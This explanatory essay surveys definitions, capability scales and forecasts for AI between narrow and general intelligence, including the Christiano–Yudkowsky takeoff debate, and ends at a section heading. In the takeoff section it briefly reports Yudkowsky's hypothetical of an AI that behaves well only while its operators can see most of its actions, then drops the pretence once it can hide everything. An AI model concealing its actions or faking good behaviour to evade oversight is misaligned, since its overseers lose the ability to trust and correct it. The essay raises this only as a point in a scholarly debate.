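# How likely is AI between narrow and general intelligence, and when? Expert and public views

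## What lies between narrow and general AI

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort systems into three kinds. Narrow AI, or weak AI, does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across roughly the whole range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would outdo them across that range. Many recent systems do far more than one thing but still can't do everything a person can. Intermediate AI means any system that is broader than narrow AI but falls short of general AI.

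AI between narrow and general has no agreed name. One informal proposal, from around 2019, is *artificial expert intelligence*, meaning AI that has generalised across a cluster of related tasks without being general. The idea came from two systems for which "narrow" seems the wrong word. MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, mastered more than 50 games with a single learning method, though it has to train afresh for each one. GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, learned only to continue a piece of text, but this enabled it to write stories and song lyrics and even play rudimentary chess.

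Forecasts can be badly wrong if they leave out AI that falls between narrow and general. Suppose someone in 2019 believed that making a convincing five-minute video of an invented person talking would require general AI, and that general AI was fifty years away. That person would have expected such videos in the late 2060s. If a partly general system can make them decades earlier, that date is wrong even if the forecast for general AI was right.

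Where intermediate AI ends depends on the definition of general AI, and definitions differ a lot. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level in essentially every cognitive task, and concedes that no human meets that standard. A system could meet Hendrycks's definition and still be well within the intermediate stage under Aguirre's.

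### Why date and capability come apart

One can also define a middle by time. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) sought common ground between people who worry about today's AI and people who worry about human-level AI. He lists six dimensions that could separate a near, a medium and a long term: the calendar date, feasibility (how hard the AI is to build), certainty (how sure anyone can be that it will work), capability, impact on the society of its time, and urgency.

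These vary separately, and Baum's definitions mix two of them. He defines near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that already exists or has a clear path to being built, and long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is whatever fits neither definition.

He gives two cases in which the calendar date does not match the rest. The US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H bomber, which dates from the 1960s, through the 2050s. If the plane keeps a 2020 algorithm until then, near-term AI will still be in use in the 2050s. This is plausible, since a 2016 report found some US nuclear weapon systems still running on 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. Conversely, some AI researchers expected human-level AI quite soon, and if they were right, "long-term" AI could arrive within 25 years.

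Intermediate AI is defined by its capability, and when it will arrive is a separate question. A language model that anyone can use today is near-term by Baum's feasibility test and intermediate in capability. A weapon that reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians was medium-term AI when Baum wrote, but it would still be narrow.

### The Levels of AGI grid

The best-known scale of AI capability comes from Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI and related concepts. All nine stress generality, the range of tasks a system can do, but some leave out performance, how well it does them. The paper's scale is a grid that covers both. Its two columns are narrow, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general, for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including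 metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. Its six rows are levels of performance. The example systems in the grid are as of September 2023.

| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
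| 2: Competent | at least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none yet (superintelligence) |

Each percentile compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is measured against that of fluent, literate adults, not the whole population. To earn a given rating, a general system must reach that level on most tasks. A system that beat 90% of skilled adults at a third of all tasks, but only 30% of them at the rest, would still be at Level 1. ChatGPT therefore qualified as "Emerging AGI" in 2023, because it was Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at most other tasks.

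Morris and colleagues decline to specify what share of tasks counts as "most." They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, and they offer no benchmark that would determine the exact share, so the border between Levels 1 and 2 is not precisely defined.

Intermediate AI falls mainly in the Emerging AGI cell, an awkward label for it because it already contains "AGI". The same paper places other people's definitions of AGI on different rows of the grid. The definition used by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI, corresponds to Emerging. Shane Legg popularised the term to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which corresponds to Competent. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which corresponds to Exceptional. Two forecasters could therefore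 agree on what every system will do and when, but give dates for AGI that are years apart because they define it differently.

### Finer scales of generality

The grid has six rows but only two columns, narrow and general, so a system that handles a dozen unrelated tasks and nothing else doesn't clearly fit in either column. In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) add a third column between them, "Broad", for a diverse and complex set of tasks across multiple domains. They hope to see specialised generalists there, meaning systems that perform at expert level in at least one field and no worse than an unskilled person in nearly all others.

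Their stages depend on the share of tasks an AI performs at expert level. An Emerging specialised generalist is expert in one domain. A Competent one is expert at about 20% of typical tasks and matches the median skilled adult across a broad range of tasks, and an Expert one is expert at about 90%. The 20% figure comes from the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects, rather than from a count of actual tasks. The bar for expertise is also inconsistent. It is 90% of human experts in one place and the 90th percentile of skilled adults in another, and for a task like writing English these are very different groups.

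Zhang and colleagues also use two terms that could cause confusion. "Intermediate state" covers only the two lower cells of their Broad column, Emerging and Competent, where they think AI has difficulty producing much of value. This is far narrower than intermediate AI in general. "Artificial broad intelligence", their name for the current era, is closer to that general meaning. They date the era from the start of self-supervised training, in which a model learns from raw text by predicting the next word and needs few hand-labelled examples.

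Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, go further and treat generality as a matter of degree. Above a null value, G.0, they have five steps:

- G.1: the system masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer that even to close neighbours.
- G.2: it masters a family of tasks with a common structure, such as board games.
- G.3: it works across domains that draw on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
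- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do the entire suite.

Artificial expert intelligence is roughly G.2, on the border of narrow AI, and intermediate AI proper is G.3 and G.4. These levels are coarse, so a decade of progress could in principle take place within G.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car G.2, but they rate both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later, more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools G.3. They record the difference between those two on other scales, for autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of the goals a system can pursue.

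Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single level with a profile of ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. It proposes testing a system on each faculty and reporting what percentage of a human sample the system beats. A system in the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning would count as short of human generality, and the profile would show where it fell short. This approach suits AI's jaggedness, meaning that AI beats experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy.

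The human sample is adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have the skill in question. Its 50th percentile is therefore probably easier to reach than "Competent" on the older grid. For now, the paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Measurement is the main weakness of all these schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate AI agents, gives formulas for navigation, tool use and reliability. For generality, it presents the scales of Morris and of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, both of which are described in words, not formulas.

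### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" refers instead to AI's effects on society, usually a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Baum considered defining long-term AI this way and noted that the definition would include narrow systems if they displaced enough workers. He decided against it because words like "large" and "transformative" are vague, and because the AI of 2020 arguably already met the definition.

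High capability doesn't guarantee wide effects, either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that to change society at large, a technology must not only be general but also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions. Morris and colleagues rate what a system could do whether or not anyone deploys it, because laws or public unease may keep a capable system from being used. A general system might therefore change little in its first years, while intermediate AI might transform the economy without ever becoming general.

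### Three systems on four scales

MuZero, Gato and a frontier agent of 2026 serve as examples. DeepMind presented Gato in 2022. It is one network with one set of weights that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. The frontier agent is a large language model that can browse, run code and work through a long task with little supervision. Aguirre's terms form a fourth scale. He calls a system "general-purpose" if it adapts to various tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for, and grades such systems as human-competitive ("AGI [weak]"), expert-competitive ("AGI [partial]") or full AGI.

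Only Aguirre lists MuZero by name, and none of the four schemes lists Gato or a 2026 agent. The other placements follow from the wording of the definitions.

| System | Morris and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Aguirre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero | Superhuman Narrow AI | Superhuman, Narrow column | G.1 or G.2 | general-purpose AI |
| Gato | fits neither column well | Broad column, "Intermediate state" | G.3 | general-purpose AI, below "weak" AGI |
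| 2026 frontier agent | Emerging or Competent AGI | at least an Emerging specialised generalist | G.3 or G.4 | at least "AGI [weak]", arguably "AGI [partial]" |

MuZero's classification depends on whether we count the trained network or the learning method. Each trained network plays one game, which makes it G.1, and the Levels grid lists MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, as narrow. The learning method works for dozens of games, which is presumably why Aguirre classifies MuZero as general-purpose. That classification is hard to reconcile with his description of narrow AI as AI that needs retraining for new tasks.

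Gato is broad but mediocre. DeepMind tested it on 604 tasks, and on about 450 of them it reached at least half of an expert's score. A scale of breadth alone puts it level with ChatGPT-3.5, a ranking few users would accept. Gato is even harder to place on the Levels grid, because its tasks are too varied to be "clearly scoped" but fall far short of the range the general column requires. Its row is also a guess, because the grid's rows are based on percentiles of skilled adults, and half an expert's score can't be converted to a percentile.

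The scales' disagreement over the 2026 agent matters more, because it concerns whether the agent is already general AI. In March 2025 Aguirre thought that OpenAI's o3 model, with tools, was possibly at expert level in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. A later frontier agent should do at least as well, so on his terms the 2026 agent is already AGI of a kind. Its place on the Levels grid depends on the required share of tasks, which Morris and colleagues left open. G.4 requires a majority of cognitive domains, but there is no agreed list of them. Some people say that such agents are already general AI, and refuting them with these scales would require further choices about what to count.

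### How to read a forecast

Forecasters need a clearly defined event to predict. Metaculus, a forecasting site, defines "weakly general AI" as a single system that passes a fixed list of tests. Surveys more often describe a capability and ask when AI will have it.

The headline figure is usually the median, or middle answer. Suppose five people name the year by which they think general AI is as likely as not, and they answer 2028, 2030, 2035, 2060 and 2100. The median is 2035. If another five answer 2033, 2034, 2035, 2036 and 2037, their median is also 2035, although their answers span only four years instead of 72. Baum criticizes surveys of AI researchers because medians conceal this range, and he found that only one of the studies he compared had published its full data. However, a median can still be used when some people answer "never". If the person who said 2100 switched to "never",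 the median would stay at 2035, while an average would no longer make sense.

Each answer also represents a range of possible dates. Someone whose median is 2035 might see a 10% chance that the event happens in 2028 or earlier and a 10% chance that it happens after 2080. A median of 2035 means even odds of a later date, so if the event hasn't happened by 2036, that would be little evidence against the forecast.

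A conditional forecast applies only if something else is true, but people tend to drop the condition when they repeat the number. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that general AI arrives before 2100 and says that, *if* it does, the median year is 2045. The overall probability of general AI by 2045 is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. It reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%, which might not happen until 2075. The same beliefs could therefore give a median of 2045 with the condition and 2075 without it. If the chance of arrival before 2100 were 40%, there would be no unconditional median this century. Similarly, someone who doubts that current trends will continue can accept a forecast that assumes they will and still expect a much later date.

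Comparing median dates can also mislead about how long the intermediate stage will last. If one forecaster expects intermediate AI in 2026 and general AI in 2050, a second expects them in 2030 and 2031, and a third in 2040 and 2042, the median dates are 2030 and 2042, twelve years apart. But the forecasters expect the stage to last 24 years, one year and two years respectively, so the median expected length is two years.

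## Whether an intermediate stage has to exist

Any forecast of how long the intermediate stage will last assumes there will be one. People who study AI's future have mostly debated this assumption as part of a question about *takeoff*, AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the debate to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI. Hanson expected gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention helps people make the next. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also argued for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage in a discussion with Christiano, published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

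### Christiano's case for gradual change

Christiano's argument runs as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would bring almost as much economic growth and almost as much military power.
3. Therefore weaker AI will already have transformed the world when incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

Christiano's support for the first premise is largely economic. He argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, half that sum would probably have bought an AI that could transform the world six months earlier, and earned the company enormous profits in the meantime. He expects people to see general AI coming and to invest heavily, so he doubts that they would leave such an opportunity unused. Similarly, he argues that if generality is very useful, designers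 will sacrifice speed and low cost to get it early, and the first general systems will be weaker than people.

He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

"Slow" here can still mean a few years, although in *Superintelligence* Nick Bostrom uses the word only for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, according to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In Tom Davidson's model, takeoff is also gradual, but AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in only about three years, according to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. So a gradualist can expect a fairly short intermediate stage.

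*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that output is also an imperfect measure of gradual progress, because AI could improve steadily but barely affect the economy until it was close to transforming it. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and everything else grows by 3% a year. If AI output triples every year, total output more than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and Christiano's test classifies the takeoff as slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, total output rises by only about a quarter in the four years before that doubling begins, and the test classifies the takeoff as fast. Yet AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases. The essay acknowledges that slow takeoff would become likely if AI also made the rest of the economy much more productive.

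### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. His argument also has premises that one can accept or reject separately:

1. Humans and chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design, and natural selection separated them with fairly few genetic changes.
2. Those changes opened up many fields at once. A brain selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans could also, it turned out, design a nuclear plant.
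3. So at least one small addition to a mind's design can make it vastly more general.
4. AI developers could find such an addition before weaker systems have had time to spread through the economy.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems come first, but he objects to Christiano's second premise, that a system with nearly all the technology must have nearly all the effect. An almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one. In a pile, each generation of neutrons is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the multiple is 0.999, a million neutrons fall to about 45 after 10,000 generations, but if it is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. He thinks that AI able to improve itself could cross a similar threshold.

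He also sees thresholds outside the AI itself. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if regulators still take months. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would behave well to avoid getting caught, but might stop once it could hide everything. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend, without doubling in any four-year period, until general AI abruptly ends the world.

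Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for general usefulness, so the sudden appearance of this trait in humans may reflect what evolution selected for rather than the nature of intelligence. When people build a technology, the qualities they work on usually improve steadily, while the ones they neglect can change suddenly. AI companies want usefulness and will work on it directly.

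Yudkowsky accepts that this should alter the curve somewhat, but he says natural selection still found a small change with a huge effect, so such changes exist regardless of what it was selecting for. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* adds that human developers might also overlook a simple change for a long time. Computing power and data would grow in the meantime, so the neglected idea might work better when someone finally tried it. That would explain how worse research could make sudden progress more likely, which an objector in that exchange found odd.

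The evolutionary argument shows that a small change in design can have very large effects. But evolution is a single case, so we can't infer from it how common such changes are or whether today's training methods lead to one. Yudkowsky himself says that gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small corrections, may be genuinely different from evolution. He also finds it "very plausibly true" that the first general AI will be weaker than a human. The main question is then how long it will stay weaker. Christiano's argument requires this to last years, but his first premise doesn't establish that, because a series of small improvements can happen within a week.

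### How often technologies jump

If jumps are common in technology generally, a jump in AI needs less explanation. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to count them. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose a way to measure each, and collected historical data. They estimated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new data point was. In their example, a quantity stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

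They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. A "robust" jump was one that, in their judgment, clearly departed from the earlier trend. Across 38 trends, they found:

| | All jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the 14 large, robust jumps to ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor. Before nuclear weapons, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight, over about a thousand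 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure.

These counts give quite different odds depending on how one uses them. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, or about 2% over twenty years. But such jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. The second figure seems more relevant to general AI, because the question is whether AI will reach a particular level by a jump, whenever it gets there. Both figures are probably too high for technology as a whole, since the researchers deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those were large and robust, as it tentatively assumes, the share would be 8%, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

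Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". AI Impacts says that no argument it has seen justifies thinking a large jump in AI is more likely than the base rate, which it calls extremely low. However, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* deals separately with quantities that rise above zero for the first time, as happens with every new kind of thing. If general AI is a new kind of thing and not a high point on an existing curve, the historical rate is weaker evidence about it.

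The data give some support to Christiano's reply about evolution. Sixteen of the trends measured features of a product that were good to have but not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This fits the idea that neglected qualities change more suddenly, although Grace leaves open whether direct effort makes progress smoother.

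Only two of the trends concerned AI: the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and accuracy at labelling images. Neither had a jump of even ten years. The study did not cover Go, which matters because Yudkowsky's favourite recent example is AlphaGo, which broke the trend in Go with, he says, very little new technology. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and asked whether neural networks would even be noticeable on a graph of chess programs' quality over time.

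### A gradual stage with an abrupt end

The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. Planes had become faster and flown further since 1903, but none could affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one had a range of about 1,600 miles. In 1919 Alcock and Brown made the crossing at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gains entered the record at once. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump, and Grace thinks someone watching trends in rocket speed could plausibly have predicted it.

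AI might also have an intermediate stage that lasts for years, followed by a sudden last step. A 2026 analogy compares this to liquid helium, which becomes a superfluid when it cools below about 2.2 kelvin and can then flow without viscosity. Viscosity represents AI's need for human help. A supermarket scanner reads clean barcodes, for example, but a clerk has to deal with missing barcodes and crushed tomatoes. AI could automate 20%, 50% or 80% of tasks and still need someone to handle whatever goes wrong. That need would disappear once AI could notice and fix its own mistakes on every task.

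This assumes that dealing with the unexpected is a single ability, which AI gains all at once, and that most of the benefit comes only when no human is needed. Neither is obvious. A person who takes six minutes to sort out each problem can look after ten systems that each fail once an hour, or 1,600 that each fail once in a 160-hour working month. The savings grow steadily as failures become rarer, with no sudden jump when they stop entirely. A threshold is more plausible where no human could step in quickly enough, or where the law requires one person per machine until the machine is safe alone. The final step to full automation could therefore be abrupt in some occupations and gradual in others.

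### Ten abilities and no single date

A different objection is that AI's abilities are uneven, whereas the arguments so far treat AI as weaker or stronger overall. Dating the start and end of an intermediate stage requires a single quantity that rises past two thresholds. If AI's abilities improve at different rates, the dates depend on which ability one picks, so the stage is partly a product of that choice. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects on the world.

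The ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues show how many abilities there are to choose from. Eight of them are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text, movement and computer control
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and inhibition

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these together.

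The intermediate stage can still have an end date if AI's abilities develop unevenly. Burnell and colleagues still call AGI a "critical milestone", and they describe two results that could mark the end of the stage. In the first, a system beats the human median on all ten faculties, and in the second, it reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. If AI passed the median for reasoning in 2024, for memory in 2029 and for learning, the last of the ten, in 2034, it would achieve the first result in 2034. The slowest faculty therefore determines the date, and uneven progress lengthens the intermediate stage rather than eliminating it.

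The objection is stronger against exact dates. Burnell and colleagues want to test a whole system, including its tools, and acknowledge that the same model will then seem more or less intelligent depending on the software around it. Its score on a faculty also depends on how the testers combine the tasks, and can vary widely between attempts. Two careful laboratories could easily put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold. This would make the dates uncertain, but a stage that lasted ten years would still be easy to recognise.

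### The record since 2020

In 2021 Yudkowsky described MuZero and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", less deep than a chimpanzee's. He said that nobody had yet seen anything between the methods of the time and humans in generality. Gato, ChatGPT and agents that carry out long tasks have appeared since, so AI has not gone straight from narrow to general, and Christiano's first premise has held up well. This counts against Yudkowsky less than it might, because he had allowed that other things might come before human-level AI and "hang around for a few years", and that if GPT-3 counted as one of them, those years had already begun.

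The second premise remains largely untested. World output still grows by a few per cent a year, far below the 19% that a four-year doubling requires. Yudkowsky expected this, but Christiano's view also implies it for the period before AI is powerful enough, and someone who thinks AI will stall would predict it too. Christiano's forecast fails only if output doubles in one year, or AI takes over, without a four-year doubling first. Growth of 10% a year, driven by AI that still needed people, would be good evidence for him.

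Steady progress so far is also weak evidence against an abrupt last step. Planes improved for sixteen years before one crossed the Atlantic without stopping, and ships held the record for the crossing throughout that time. Better evidence would be how often people have to rescue AI agents in real work, and whether that rate falls gradually or suddenly. Testing successive systems on the same ten faculties would show whether AI's weakest abilities are catching up with its strongest. But Burnell and colleagues point out that existing tests have gaps and that many good benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

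## The view that intermediate AI is already here

People who say that the long-awaited stage of AI has already arrived may mean either that today's models are intermediate or that they are already general. A model can't be both under a single definition of general AI. The two camps often agree on what the models can do but disagree on what "general" requires.

### Why "narrow" stopped fitting

Few people now defend calling the leading models narrow. The word was already a poor fit in 2022 for DeepMind's Gato, which could perform 604 tasks, though its breadth was limited because DeepMind had trained it on examples of those tasks. Large language models went further, producing translations, poems and working programs on request, often for uses that nobody had planned for in training.

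In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft described GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. *Four Phases of AGI*, an essay for policymakers, quotes that passage and classes such systems as "below-human AGI", meaning that they can do many kinds of task but are worse than people on average. Both labels describe intermediate AI. When the essay was written, AI agents could not yet finish long tasks, and adversaries could easily make the models fail. The essay suggested that this phase might run from GPT-3's release in 2020 until 2025, with human-level systems following from 2025 to 2028.

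According to one informal argument from 2026, which avoids the word AGI, we are deep in the intermediate phase. Ten years earlier, the argument goes, almost everyone would have called a single model AGI if it could write poetry, analyse images and hold a coherent conversation, but now that such models exist, most people can see what they lack. Someone who thinks the models are general could cite the same history and say that the models met the old standard and people then raised it.

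### The case that they are already general

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made this case in 2023 by comparing the best language models to ENIAC, completed in 1945. ENIAC was very poor by later standards, but people still recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to see the 2023 models the same way. Their argument allows a system to be general and still perform badly, so the models' failure rate doesn't refute it.

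Four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, set a higher bar in a 2026 commentary in *Nature*. Erika Johnson, who described the commentary for the university, presents an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.
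2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mind or superhuman ability.
3. We judge other people's intelligence from increasingly demanding evidence, without any single decisive test, and we should judge machines the same way.
4. The best models can hold an adequate conversation. They also reach expert level, with gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They have not made revolutionary scientific discoveries, but very few people have.
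5. So if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

In March 2025 another group at the university reported a direct test of conversation. Judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans.

Chen and colleagues answer most objections by comparing models with people. They liken models' confident falsehoods to people's false memories and biases. They respond to the objection that models have no bodies by citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. When critics object that models can't do everything, they reply that humans can't either, since no human can control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. They also reject tests based on speed or profit, which they regard as possible results of intelligence rather than part of it.

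Human examples work well against any one requirement for intelligence, because we can usually find a person who lacks that ability and whom we still call intelligent. They work less well against several requirements at once. Hawking could barely move, but he could remember last week's work and build on it. A person with severe amnesia can't do that, but can usually see, move and notice when something is going wrong. A model that has no body, produces false statements and has no memory of yesterday's conversation combines deficits that we almost never see in one person, so human examples give little guidance on what to call it.

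In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the commentary changes the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that success on known tests is weak evidence of this because developers can train for the tests. Tricks can work even on the Turing test, which a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges.

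They also argue that a system can produce the right output through the wrong process. In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland reported that pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could do so with photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't show that pigeons reason abstractly. A supporter of Chen and colleagues can reply that a strange process matters only if it leads to failures somewhere. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have an example of such a failure. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often became less confident or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident answers.

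Their dismissal of AI's mathematical results is harder to assess. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they say that AI proofs of open problems come mostly from searching quickly and recombining known techniques. In its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, OpenAI reported that the model had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240. A proof can be new and still recombine old techniques, as much human mathematics does, so this result doesn't settle whether the model's ability is general.

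### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace such arguments with a score. Its standard for AGI is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10%, so a total of 100% means AGI.

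| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
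| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | producing ideas fluently, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | interpreting and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | quick reading, comparison and reaction | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4, which Bubeck and colleagues had called an early AGI, scores only 27%. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over it came from processing images and sound, which the version of GPT-4 that the paper scored could not do at all. The remaining points may be much harder to gain, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that AI is 57% of the way to AGI in years or in difficulty.

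The score doesn't measure usefulness at work or physical skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities in the underlying theory, including touch, smell and coordinated movement. The definition specifies kinds of task and gives examples rather than setting a fixed exam, and anyone may judge whether a model can do the tasks.

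A high total score can conceal a serious weakness in long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling the plot of a film from last weekend or applying a format that colleagues agreed on earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because without it a model has to relearn the context of every interaction. Yet it counts for only ten points of the total. GPT-5 scores zero on it, and perfect memory storage would raise its total only from 57% to 67%. The paper points out that a model with full marks on everything else would score 90% despite having a kind of amnesia, and recommends publishing the full profile of scores as well as the total.

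The paper also compares the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Adding up the scores doesn't fit that comparison well, because strong abilities make up for weak ones and a crippling gap can look minor. Multiplying them would fit better, but it can exaggerate a tiny improvement. If each of GPT-5's ten scores is written as a fraction of its maximum, their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is 0%, because GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage. A single point out of ten for memory storage would raise the result to 49%.

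The score also depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to 44% without any change in what it can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that, although the underlying theory is well established, the grader chooses the weights, the rule for combining scores and the conditions for testing memory.

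Newer models would presumably score higher, but in August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra would be an awkward case because in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it can keep notes and search its earlier work after it fills its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). With such notes, a model could plausibly recall an address that a user mentioned that morning, which is one of the definition's examples.

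Whether that counts as memory is disputable. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when developers use long contexts or search tools to make up for missing memory, and they expect long contexts to fail on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. Depending on how strict they are, graders might still give Astra anything from zero to most of the ten points for memory storage.

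### GPT-6 Astra and the ARC-AGI-3 dispute

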